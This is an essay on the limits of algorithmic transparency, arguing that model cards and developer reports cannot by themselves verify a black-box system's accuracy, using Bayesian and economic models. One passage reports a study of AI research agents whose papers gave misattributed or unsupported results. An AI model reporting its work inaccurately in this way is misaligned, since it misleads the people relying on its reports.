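# The limits of algorithmic transparency: why published documentation cannot verify the accuracy of a black-box system

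## Opaque systems, accuracy figures and published documentation

Algorithmic transparency is the principle that people who use an algorithm, regulate it or are affected by its decisions should be able to see what influences those decisions. The idea goes back to the 1970s, when automated consumer credit scoring came into use. Today it mostly concerns machine learning, and developers respond largely by publishing documents. Whether these documents can establish a system's accuracy is a separate question that is hard to answer when outsiders cannot inspect the system.

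Suppose a developer offers a hospital a diagnostic model that classifies patients as diseased or healthy from their scans. The model comes with a model card, a short document that describes what the model is for, how the developer tested it and how it scored. The card lists an accuracy of 90%. The developer does not disclose the model's internals, and the hospital has to decide how much to trust the accuracy figure.

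### Trained models and the two kinds of black box

A trained model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. It receives a scan as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The model multiplies these numbers by its weights and adds the results, repeating this through many layers if it is a neural network. The output is another number, such as a disease score between 0 and 1. A threshold then turns the score into a yes-or-no result. If the threshold is 0.5, a scan that scores 0.7 counts as diseased.

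A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It compares the model's output with the correct answer on many example cases, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The developer chooses the type of model and the training data but, as *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) points out, has only limited influence on how the finished model solves its problem. The developer may therefore be unable to explain why a particular scan scored 0.7.

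In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes two meanings of "black box". A model can be too complicated for any human to understand, or it can be proprietary and kept secret by its owner. Many models are both, but the consequences differ. If a complicated model is open, outsiders at least know its variables and form, and they can study its parts. They may not even be able to submit a case to a secret model and see the output, however simple the model is.

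Rudin's example of a simple but secret model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. It uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin cites evidence that the underlying model is not complicated, and a three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes predicts equally well. Rudin also notes that competitors can easily reverse-engineer a very simple secret formula, which gives its owner a reason to make it more complicated.

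Publishing a model's weights ends the secrecy but does not make the model less complex. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes a model as opaque when so many elements of its processing matter that a person cannot follow the steps in a reasonable time. Someone who has all the weights of a large neural network can compute its output for any given scan, but cannot tell from the weights how often the model will be right on the next thousand patients. To estimate that, they have to run the model on cases whose correct answers they already know, which is how accuracy figures are produced.

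### What an accuracy figure measures

Accuracy is the share of cases in a stated population for which a system's output matches the correct answer. The correct answer for a case is its label, which must come from a source other than the system being tested. The test set is the set of labelled cases used to calculate the accuracy figure.

A real product shows the arithmetic. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covers products approved in Japan, lists one for COVID-19 with a test set of 190 cases. The labels came from PCR, a laboratory test for the virus's genetic material: 83 cases were positive and the other 107 negative. The public documents give a sensitivity of 77.1% and a specificity of 90.7%, and from these the counts follow:

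| | PCR positive | PCR negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| Software negative | 19 | 97 | 116 |
| Total | 83 | 107 | 190 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the software got right, (64 + 97) / 190, or 84.7%. Sensitivity is the share of infected cases that it caught, 64 / 83, or 77.1%. The false-alarm rate is the share of uninfected cases that it wrongly flagged, 10 / 107, or 9.3%. Specificity is the share of uninfected cases that it correctly left unflagged, 97 / 107, or 90.7%.

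An accuracy figure such as the 84.7% depends on the system, the population and the labelling rule, and it has no definite meaning until all three are fixed. If only 10 people in 100 were infected, and the software's sensitivity and false-alarm rate stayed the same, accuracy would rise to about 89%, because the software does better on uninfected cases and they would make up more of the total. If a panel of radiologists had supplied the labels instead of PCR, some of the 190 cases would probably have been labelled differently, and the figure would have changed too. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* calls for the full table of counts partly because the mix of cases can change any single metric. Many of the studies it reviewed did not give enough numbers to reconstruct that table.

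NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in its 2026 publication AI 800-3. According to a summary by the news site Executive Gov, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is an estimate of performance across the broader population of similar questions. The hospital cares about generalized accuracy because its own patients are not in the developer's test set.

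Accuracy figures also depend on the chosen threshold. Lowering it catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Another COVID-19 product in the Japanese review reached a sensitivity of 87.5% when every result of "medium or higher confidence" was counted as positive, but its specificity was only 37.1%, so it flagged nearly 63% of the uninfected cases. Developers often report AUC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, which doesn't depend on any single threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

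Finally, any measured proportion carries some luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test cases as random draws from a much larger population. If the measured accuracy is p and there are n independent cases, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured figure and the population's true one, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For the 190 COVID-19 cases, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from about 80% to about 90%. The formula assumes that the cases are independent. When test questions come in related groups, such as several questions on one passage of text, the true uncertainty is larger. Miller found it to be three times larger on one reading-comprehension benchmark. Several scans of the same patient would raise the same problem. The standard error also measures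 only chance variation from sampling, so it does not account for wrong labels or a miscounted table.

### The documents that developers publish

Several kinds of document now include accuracy figures or the facts needed to interpret them. A datasheet describes a dataset, including its source and composition. A supplier fact sheet, a format from IBM, describes a whole AI system as a customer would receive it. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared three documentation frameworks with 26 guidelines on AI ethics and found that only the fact sheets include a question about how the supplier keeps a model accurate over time.

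System cards also cover more than a single model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the concept, on the argument that risk arises where data, model and product interact. System cards for large language models have grown into long reports. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed documents from five leading developers and found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 covered biological risk, cybersecurity, deception and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) by several outside organisations.

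Company transparency reports are older than any of these and cover an organisation's conduct over a period. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, trace them to 2010, when Google first published counts of government requests to remove content or hand over information. 88 technology companies had issued such reports by 2021. Bommasani and colleagues propose a version for AI developers with 100 fixed indicators, so that companies could not choose what to report. They also acknowledge that social media companies rarely gave outsiders enough access to validate the numbers in their reports.

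The model card is the most widely used format for a single model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed it as a record of one or two pages, with results broken down by group, because an average can hide a high error rate for some of the people concerned. They filled in a card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its nine sections run as follows:

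| Section | Entry for the smiling detector |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 1, 2018, by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto; a neural network first trained to recognise faces, then adjusted to detect smiles |
| Intended use | Adding cartoon smiles to photos, providing details for blind people, finding smiling photos; not suitable for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Age and gender, as annotators judged them from appearance; skin type, camera and lighting are relevant too, but no public smile dataset records them |
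| Metrics | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Training data | The training portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs |
| Evaluation data | The test portion of CelebA, as a basic proof of concept |
| Quantitative analyses | The error rates for each age and gender group, separately and in combination |
| Ethical considerations | The faces are those of public figures |
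| Caveats and recommendations | No data on race or skin type; only two gender classes |

The metrics section reports error rates by group instead of the single accuracy figure a marketing page would give. The breakdown shows that when the model labels someone as smiling, it is wrong more often for older men than for other groups. An average would have hidden this difference, which prospective users can act on.

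The format calls for less disclosure about the model itself. Mitchell and colleagues recommend evaluation data that third parties can obtain, but they accept that training data may be proprietary, and they do not want the model details section to force companies to reveal their training techniques. In their other example card, for a toxic-comment classifier, the training data entry begins with "Proprietary". A developer can therefore complete every section of a card while keeping the model closed.

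Mitchell and colleagues wrote that, because the format is flexible, a model card's usefulness and accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself". They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading results, whether intended or not. They therefore described the card as one tool among many, alongside third-party auditing, adversarial testing by technical and non-technical analysts, and better channels for user feedback. A stricter template would still leave readers dependent on the card's creator, because they cannot use the card to verify its own claims.

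### How completely developers fill in the cards

Many published cards fall well short of the smiling detector's. Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), 67% of the models there have a card, and the median card is about 238 words long.

The most careful count of what model cards contain was done by hand, in *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025). Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues had four annotators check 39 elements of the card for each of the 500 most downloaded models for a common task, classifying text as positive, negative or neutral. About 74% of the cards had no information on how the developer had evaluated the model, 68% had none on the training data, 96% had none on bias, risks and limitations, and 99% had none on uses to avoid.

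A much larger automated survey, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), had similar results. It used an extraction tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Model-card documentation scored 19.5% on average, and the tool found a named dataset for 39% of the models and technical limitations for 17%. These figures are probably somewhat too low, because the tool found no statement of intended use for any model, whereas the annotators in the hand count found at least partial information on direct use in about 15% of cards. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction logic may affect which fields appear.

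Mamirov and colleagues had a more encouraging result, finding evaluation metrics in more than 90% of a varied sample of 100 Hugging Face cards. Part of the gap is probably due to which models the researchers picked. Kadasi and colleagues found that frequently downloaded models tend to have fuller cards, and their sample of 500 includes many models that hardly anyone downloads. Even in the sample of 100, comparing cards is laborious because they use 947 different section names, 97 of them for information about usage.

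Kadasi and colleagues' claim that about 88% of model authors overstate performance is poorly supported. Almost none of the model cards gave details of the evaluation data, so the researchers tested the models on other datasets from similar domains, where most scored lower than their cards reported. But a model can score well on one population and worse on another, so both figures can be accurate. The comparison is good evidence that the reported scores do not carry over to new data, but weak evidence that anyone inflated them.

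Public documentation of medical AI is thin, even though medicine has regulators. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024 and finds complete sensitivity and specificity figures for less than a fifth of them. Model cards are not yet widely used for clinical AI, according to *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, although bodies such as the Coalition for Health AI in the United States promote them.

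The hospital with the 90% card is better off in that respect than many buyers. Suppose the card also gives the table of counts for a test set of 1,000 scans, the source of the labels, the standard error and a breakdown by age and sex. The hospital's staff can use the counts to check the arithmetic behind the 90%. But every number in their calculation came from the developer, and they have seen neither the scans nor the model.

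## Why a report cannot confirm its own accuracy

The 90% on the hospital's card may well be true. The card alone still gives the hospital little reason to believe it, and the same goes for any report in which a developer states the accuracy of its own system, however long. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer chooses the words and numbers in the report.
2. The developer could write the same words and numbers whether or not the system is as accurate as they state.
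3. Evidence supports a claim only if that evidence is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false.
4. The report therefore supports the claim only as far as the reader has other grounds to think that its author is honest and competent, and would have written something different about a worse system.

The developer still controls the content even where a law prescribes the headings. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, examined a draft of the European Union's AI Act, which required providers of high-risk systems to give users instructions that included the system's level of accuracy. A provider could comply fully by supplying statistics about the outputs while revealing little about how the system worked. For most systems, the provider would also have assessed its own compliance.

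Busuioc and colleagues focus mainly on explanations, which many policymakers accept as a substitute for opening the black box. A developer usually produces an explanation by fitting a simpler model to the black box's outputs. The simpler model only approximates the original and may even use different inputs. Different techniques can produce different reasons for the same decision, so the developer can choose a convenient one, and nobody outside checks whether it is accurate. An explanation attached to the hospital's card would therefore be another unverified claim by the developer.

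A model card could contain the same words if the system were worse, because nothing in the model controls what appears on the card. Unlike a thermometer's reading, which changes with the temperature whoever owns the thermometer, an accuracy figure reaches the card only through people who run the test, copy the result and decide to publish it. They can put down a different number at any step.

More detail makes a false report somewhat harder to write, because readers can check whether the numbers are consistent. Psychologists have a tool for this called statcheck. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) recounts that statcheck recomputed about 250,000 published statistics and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. But such tools pass any consistent set of numbers. A developer whose model got 820 of 1,000 scans right can report 900 and keep the numbers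 consistent by moving 80 cases in the table of counts from the cells for errors to the cells for correct answers.

### The weight of a report in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move a reader's confidence. Let A be the claim that the model is as accurate as the card states, and let R be the event that the developer publishes this card. Then

P(A | R) = P(R | A) P(A) / [P(R | A) P(A) + P(R | not A) P(not A)]

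P(A) is the hospital's confidence in the claim before it sees the card, and P(A | R) is its confidence afterwards. P(R | A) is the probability that the developer would publish this card if the claim were true, and P(R | not A) the probability that it would do so if the claim were false. Suppose the hospital starts at 50%. The table compares two kinds of report with an independent test, using made-up probabilities:

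| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report that the developer would publish either way | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |
| A report that the developer would publish less often if it were false | 0.95 | 0.60 | 61% |
| A pass in an independent test | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% |

The 61% comes from (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.775. The ratio of the two probabilities in each row determines how much the evidence changes the odds. It is 1 for the report that would appear either way, about 1.6 for the more selective one and 19 for the test. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral when it leaves beliefs unchanged whatever they were beforehand, which happens exactly when the signal is equally likely whatever the truth is.

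The hospital cannot read the 0.60 off the card, because it depends on what kind of developer wrote it. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a probability h that the developer is honest and competent enough never to publish a false figure. Otherwise, the developer is indiscriminate and puts 90% on the card regardless of the model's accuracy. Either kind of developer publishes the card for an accurate model with probability 0.95. Only the indiscriminate kind publishes it for an inaccurate model, so P(R | not A) is 0.95 × (1 − h). Starting from 50%, Bayes' rule then simplifies to

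P(A | R) = 1 / (2 − h)

| Prior confidence in the developer (h) | Confidence in the 90% after reading the card |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 37% | 61% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 95% | 95% |

The model card gives the hospital as much assurance as the independent test only if the hospital is already about 95% sure it can trust the developer. More documents from the same developer add little. A developer willing to put a false 90% figure on the model card would repeat it in the system card and the sales brochure, so the repetition is about as likely for a bad model as for a good one.

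### Deceit and honest error

The author of a false figure may know that it is false or may believe it. The difference matters for blame and prevention, but the hospital receives the same card either way. Suppose the hospital is certain that the developer is honest, but expects careless mistakes to put 90% on the cards of one in five inaccurate models. If an accurate model's card would show 90% with probability 0.95, seeing that figure raises the hospital's confidence that the model is accurate from 50% to only 83%.

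Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied how false figures arise when AI agents write up research. They used a benchmark in which nine agents each attempted fifteen open research problems and wrote a paper on each. An AI judge failed 114 of the 135 papers on research integrity. Commentators tend to describe such failures as fabrication. The benchmark's creators had released the agents' working files, so Alfaqeeh's team could trace individual numbers back to the experiments.

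Researchers labelled 211 numerical results by hand and found 53 without proper support. Only six of the 53 were missing from the agent's files. The other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The sample over-represented numbers that were easy to trace, and after correcting for this, the researchers put the misattributed share at 81%. In one case, an agent reported a standard deviation as an average error. In another, it credited a new method with the baseline's score, and a "multiplier" of 1.57 was actually a running time of 1.57 seconds. The files cannot show whether anyone intended to mislead, but the pattern looks more like poor record-keeping than invention.

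Even a reader with the files can miss such errors. A simple search for the reported value accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, because the value was usually somewhere in the files. The researchers wrote a program that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the file. It certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were properly supported. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of those it didn't certify were also fine. Even a certified number may come from a flawed experiment, because the program only checks whether the number matches the record.

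The 81% comes from one benchmark, and two members of the research team labelled the numbers, so the figure may not carry over to company documents. But the same mechanism probably applies to them. A developer can publish a wrong figure in good faith if an agent runs the tests and drafts the card, or if staff copy the wrong row of a spreadsheet. A reader who has only the card can't trace the figure to its source.

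### Penalties for false reports

Economists would call the hospital a principal and the developer its agent. An agent acts on the principal's behalf, but it has its own interests and knows more than the principal about how well it did the work. It is therefore tempted to skimp on work the principal cannot observe and to spend effort on the figures the principal will see. However, a developer faces lawsuits, fines and lost customers if someone discovers that a figure is false. This gives the hospital some reason to believe the card, but how much depends on how likely discovery is.

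Suppose a false figure brings the developer a gain G. Someone detects it with probability q, and detection costs the developer a penalty F, which includes future sales lost through a damaged reputation. For a developer who cares only about expected profit, lying stops paying only if

qF > G, or equivalently F > G / q

If outsiders re-check 2% of published figures, and a re-check always exposes a false one, the penalty must exceed 50 times the gain to deter false reporting. A false figure that brings in $1 million of extra profit would need a penalty of more than $50 million. If re-checks expose only half of the false figures they cover, the chance of exposure falls to 1% and the required penalty doubles. If outsiders re-check half of all figures and expose every false one they check, the penalty only needs to exceed twice the gain.

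The inequality leaves out scruples, and managers may fear a small chance of ruin more than its expected cost would suggest. Both make honesty more likely than the inequality implies. But a small company may go bankrupt long before it has paid 50 times its gain, which limits its actual penalty.

A large company with many repeat customers has more to lose, so its reputation is better evidence. But somebody still needs information from outside the report to discover that the figure was false. A hospital that never learns which patients the model wrongly cleared has no reason to sue. Liability therefore depends on outside checks and cannot replace them. It also deters lies better than honest mistakes, because a developer who believes the 90% figure does not think it is lying, although the threat of a fine may persuade it to test more carefully.

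Moderate penalties may not produce honest reports either. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models a sender who knows its own quality and wants a receiver to think it higher. Exaggeration is penalized, for instance through random audits that lead to fines, and each further step of exaggeration adds a larger penalty than the last. In the equilibria that Kartik studies, almost every sender exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts every claim, so it would underrate a sender who told the truth.

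Senders near the top of the scale run out of room to exaggerate, so some of them bunch together on the highest claims, however strong the deterrent to lying. Accuracy has a ceiling of 100%, so if the model applies, readers would have the most trouble telling apart the systems with the most impressive cards. Stronger deterrents still reduce exaggeration, which almost disappears when they are very strong.

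### Silence, checkable disclosure and cheap talk

Some economic models imply that sellers will reveal everything voluntarily, because buyers assume the worst about anything a seller withholds. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. A seller who knows how many apples are in a box may say as little as they like but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty. The seller can therefore do no better than to state the exact number.

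Milgrom reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything relevant. On this reasoning, a developer with a good model would publish its accuracy, and a missing figure would suggest that the model is inaccurate.

Both models assume that buyers can check what sellers tell them. Grossman limits his argument to statements that anyone can verify after the sale at no cost, such as the number of oranges in a box or the weight of a diamond. This excludes a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. He adds that where checking is free, an honest seller would guarantee its statements, so buyers would treat a statement without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. The hospital cannot count correct diagnoses as a buyer counts oranges,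 so without an outside check, the 90% on its card is no more informative than a blank entry.

Grossman also considers quality that is too costly to verify directly. The seller can then offer a warranty against an event both sides can observe, such as a car breaking down. A developer could similarly promise a refund for every missed diagnosis. This promise would be better evidence than the card because it would cost more to keep if the model were bad. But the hospital would have to discover the missed diagnoses, and Grossman assumes that the risk of the event depends only on the product's quality, while diagnostic errors also depend on the hospital's scanners and patients.

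Disclosure can be incomplete even when every statement can be checked. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that when products have several attributes and customers want different things, a firm may keep its quality secret even if disclosure is free.

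Most of the model cards that Kadasi and colleagues checked had no information about evaluation, so its absence does not seem to deter many users of published models. Those models are free, however, so users risk less by trying one than a hospital does by buying one.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, consider statements that the receiver cannot check. Economists call such communication cheap talk when the sender also loses nothing by lying. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges contains the true value. The ranges become more informative as the two sides' interests move closer together.

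A standard version of the model shows how little can get through. Let a system's quality t lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The hospital wants to rely on the system to a degree equal to t, while the developer wants it to rely on the system slightly more, at t + b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance from its preferred level. Suppose the developer has two messages, "low" and "high", with the dividing line at c. The hospital responds to each message with the average quality in that range, which is c/2 for "low" and (1 + c)/2 for "high". A developer whose quality is exactly c must be indifferent between the two responses, or developers close to the line would switch messages. Its preferred level, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

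c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], so c = ½ − 2b

If the developer wants reliance to be too high by b = 0.1, the dividing line is at 0.3, and the hospital learns only whether the quality is above or below 0.3. Three ranges would be possible only if b were less than 1/12. Once b reaches 0.25, the line falls to zero and the messages carry no information. Even if the developer reports accuracy to two decimal places, the hospital in this model should not rely on that precision.

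According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, cheap talk can reveal everything when both sides want the same thing, but is no more informative than noise when one side's gain is always the other's loss. A hospital can therefore rely more on the honesty of its own staff about a model they built for its patients. A developer that wants the sale regardless of the model's accuracy has a reason to say whatever will secure it.

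### Expert testimony

People accept most of what they know on someone else's word. John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this is often rational. A layperson who insists on working out a specialist question alone will usually do worse than one who defers to an expert, and scientists depend on each other in the same way. Perhaps a hospital may believe a developer for the same reason that a patient may believe a radiologist.

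A reader who has good grounds to trust an author should still believe the author's report. Patients usually have such grounds for trusting a radiologist, who had to pass examinations set by other people. Colleagues can also read the same scan, and a missed tumour often comes to light later. But when a developer keeps its model secret, nobody outside the company can repeat the accuracy test, and the company earns more if the reported accuracy is high.

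The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust, which means looking for evidence of honesty, competence and reliability. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) also requires evidence, defining trustworthiness as the ability to meet people's expectations in a verifiable manner.

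A developer's track record can help, but some records are more useful than others. Suppose the hospital that is 37% sure of its developer learns that outsiders tested the developer's last three models and confirmed the high figures on all three cards. An indiscriminate developer that happened to have three good models would have published the same cards. The record suggests that the developer builds good models, which is a reason to start above 50% for the next one, but the hospital still learns little about what the developer would write about a bad model.

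A confirmed poor figure is stronger evidence of honesty. Suppose the developer once published a low accuracy and an outside test agreed with it. If an honest developer would always report a bad result, and an indiscriminate one would do so only 5% of the time, this admission raises the hospital's confidence in the developer's honesty from 37% to about 92%. The hospital's confidence that a new card's 90% figure is accurate would then be about 93% instead of 61%. The effect is smaller if the developer might have published the poor figure to earn this trust.

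### The regress of trust

An independent test also relies on trust. If the hospital runs the model on its own labelled scans, it trusts its radiologists to label them correctly and the developer to supply the same model it sells. If it hires an auditor instead, it has to trust the auditor's report, which is another document. A sceptic could conclude that checking a claim only means trusting somebody else, and so is not really different from relying on a report.

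The sceptic is right that every check leaves some trust assumptions, meaning things that the reader must take as true because they cannot check them. But checks differ in how many assumptions they leave and in who could make them false:

| Basis for believing the 90% | What the hospital must still take as true | Who could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's card | The scans were representative, the labels and the count were right, the figure is the one the test produced, and the tested model is the one on sale | The developer, in every case |
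| The hospital's own test | The scans are representative, and the labels and the count are right | The hospital's staff |
| | The supplied model is the one on sale | The developer |
| An auditor's test | The scans are representative, the labels and the count are right, and the auditor reports the result honestly | The auditor |
| | The supplied model is the one on sale | The developer |

The number of assumptions is only a rough guide to reliability, since one doubtful assumption can do more damage than three safe ones. It often matters more whom the assumptions require us to trust. The hospital's radiologists gain nothing from a false accuracy figure of 90%, and the hospital can check their labels by asking other radiologists to relabel some of the scans.

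Relying on several parties instead of one also helps when a false result would require all of them to fail. Suppose the developer and an auditor each test the model, and each would report a false pass with probability 0.1. If they act independently, the probability that both do so is 0.01. If the auditor depends on the developer for its income, or copies the developer's figures, that probability rises towards 0.1.

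Bayes' rule can also account for the remaining assumptions. The independent test raised the hospital's confidence to 95% because an inaccurate model would pass only 5% of the time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer with an inaccurate model would submit a better one for the test, and that the better one would pass with probability 0.95. The chance of a false pass rises to 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 14%, and the hospital's confidence after a pass falls from 95% to 87%, still well above the 61% it got from the card. To recover the difference, the hospital needs evidence that the model it tested is the one it will use.

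## How verifiability differs from disclosure

Disclosure means making information available to outsiders, whether or not they can check it, while verification means checking a claim against evidence that the claimant does not control. A hospital that doubts the 90% accuracy figure on a model's card can ask the developer for more information about the model, which would be disclosure, or for a way to test the figure, which would allow verification. The developer can grant either request and refuse the other.

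Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, call a claim verifiable if it is precise enough to turn out wrong (falsifiable) and if evidence and arguments can help show how likely it is to be true. They do not require proof, and they expect some claims to be verifiable with more certainty than others. One developer promise they give as an example is to act in line with society's interests, but it is hard to think of an observation that would clearly show that a developer had broken this promise. They define transparency separately, as making information about a developer's operations or systems available, without mentioning checking.

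Their definition of a verifiable claim does not specify who checks it. A claim is verifiable for a particular checker, to a particular level of confidence, and with particular means, such as access to the system, labelled data, money, skill and time. The checker must be able to carry out a procedure that is much more likely to succeed if the claim is true than if it is false, and the claimant must not control the result.

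Suppose two buyers want to verify a claim that a model is 90% accurate, when it might be only 80% accurate. A small clinic has 20 labelled scans and accepts the model if it gets at least 18 right. A 90% accurate model would pass 68% of the time, but an 80% accurate one would also pass 21% of the time. A hospital with 1,000 labelled scans can set the pass mark at 870, which the 90% accurate model would almost always reach and the 80% accurate one almost never would. The hospital can verify the claim with high confidence, while the clinic has only weak evidence. Verification also takes skill. *Transparent to whom* (2018) concludes that without a critical audience, nobody can hold an algorithm accountable.

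A verifiable claim may still be false, and it may be one that nobody has ever checked.

### Four combinations

The table gives an example of each way in which disclosure and verifiability can combine.

| | An outsider can check the claim | An outsider cannot check the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes the details | The weights and the test set are public, and the card gives the model's score on that set | The card describes training scans that nobody outside the company may see |
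| The developer keeps the details secret | A hospital runs a hidden model on labelled scans that it chose itself | An insurer calls its in-house model accurate, publishes nothing about it and accepts no test cases |

If the model card says that the developer trained the model on 200,000 scans from 40 hospitals, the claim is specific and could be false. An inspector with access to the developer's servers could check it. The hospital cannot, because a model trained on half as many scans might give much the same answers for any scan it submits. Adding each patient's age and each scanner's make to the description would not help, because the hospital could not check those details either.

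In the opposite case, the developer keeps the model hidden, lets the hospital submit scans over the internet, and returns only the results. The hospital picks the scans, its own radiologists label them, and the developer never sees the labels. The hospital can then estimate the model's accuracy without learning anything about its weights or training. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) likewise argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that outsiders can establish facts about a secret program. They recommend cryptographic tools, such as commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, that let an agency show it applied one fixed rule to everybody without revealing the rule.

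Kroll and colleagues also warn that testing a black box reveals little about untested inputs, even ones that differ only slightly from those tested. This is a serious problem for a claim that the model never misses a certain kind of tumour, but less so for an accuracy figure, which is an average that a random sample can estimate without covering every case.

### What downloadable weights let outsiders check

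A developer that publishes its model's weights seems to have put everything in the open. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model as often as they like, and the developer cannot interfere. But verifiability belongs to individual claims, and a developer may make several about the same file:

| Claim | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| This file classifies 900 of the 1,000 public test scans correctly | The file, the labelled scans, the test code and a computer |
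| The developer trained it on 200,000 scans from 40 hospitals | The training data and records of the training run |
| None of the test scans was in the training data | The training data |
| The developer's online service runs this same file | Evidence from the developer's servers |
| The model will be 90% accurate on this hospital's patients | Labelled scans of those patients |

Only the score on the public test set is easy for everyone to check. Even that score can be hard to reproduce if the developer doesn't publish its test code, because small differences in how a tester runs the model can change the result.

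An outsider might try to check a developer's claims about training by repeating it, but would need the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires. Repeating the training is also expensive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores AI companies on what they disclose, reports that IBM put the total cost of one fairly small model at about $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Because training usually involves random choices, a second run would probably produce somewhat different weights even if the developer had described the first one honestly.

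The index also shows that companies that release their models' weights do not always disclose more information than companies that keep them closed. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, keeps its flagship model's weights closed and scored 72 out of 100. DeepSeek and Alibaba release weights, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, gives them only 32 and 26. An outsider can read more about Writer's model but can test DeepSeek's and Alibaba's more freely.

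### Critics of the transparency ideal

People who distrust a secret program often ask for its source code, the instructions that programmers wrote. Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing the code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a decision process is fair. Disclosure is often unnecessary because the cryptographic tools can show fairness while the code stays secret. Secrecy may also be desirable, since tax cheats who knew exactly what triggers an audit would avoid those triggers.

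Publishing a system's source code is not sufficient to verify its decisions. Even experts struggle to predict from source code what a program will do. With machine learning, the code shows how the system learns but not the rule it learned from its data. A system that keeps learning may have changed by the time anyone has analysed it. People may also doubt that the published rule was the one used in their own case. If a lottery program draws random numbers, for example, each run produces different winners, so a reader of the code cannot tell whether officials ran it once or kept running it until a friend won.

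These arguments apply only partly to accuracy. Kroll and colleagues mainly want to verify what they call procedural regularity, meaning that an authority fixed its rule in advance and applied it consistently. A diagnostic model could apply one fixed rule to every patient and still misdiagnose half of them. Their tools could rule out special treatment, but checking accuracy would still require comparing the diagnoses with the correct answers.

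In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2016) attack the broader assumption that people who can see inside a system can understand and govern it. They list ten limits of transparency. An organisation can hide an important fact by releasing it among many unimportant ones. Individuals have to find and interpret the information themselves, and most lack the time or training. Engineers with full access to image-recognition systems have been unable to say exactly where mistakes came from.

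Some of their ten limits concern power more than knowledge. Exposure, for instance, achieves little if the company can safely ignore it. Verification has the same weakness. A hospital that finds that a model is 80% accurate instead of 90% benefits only if it can refuse to buy the model or get its money back.

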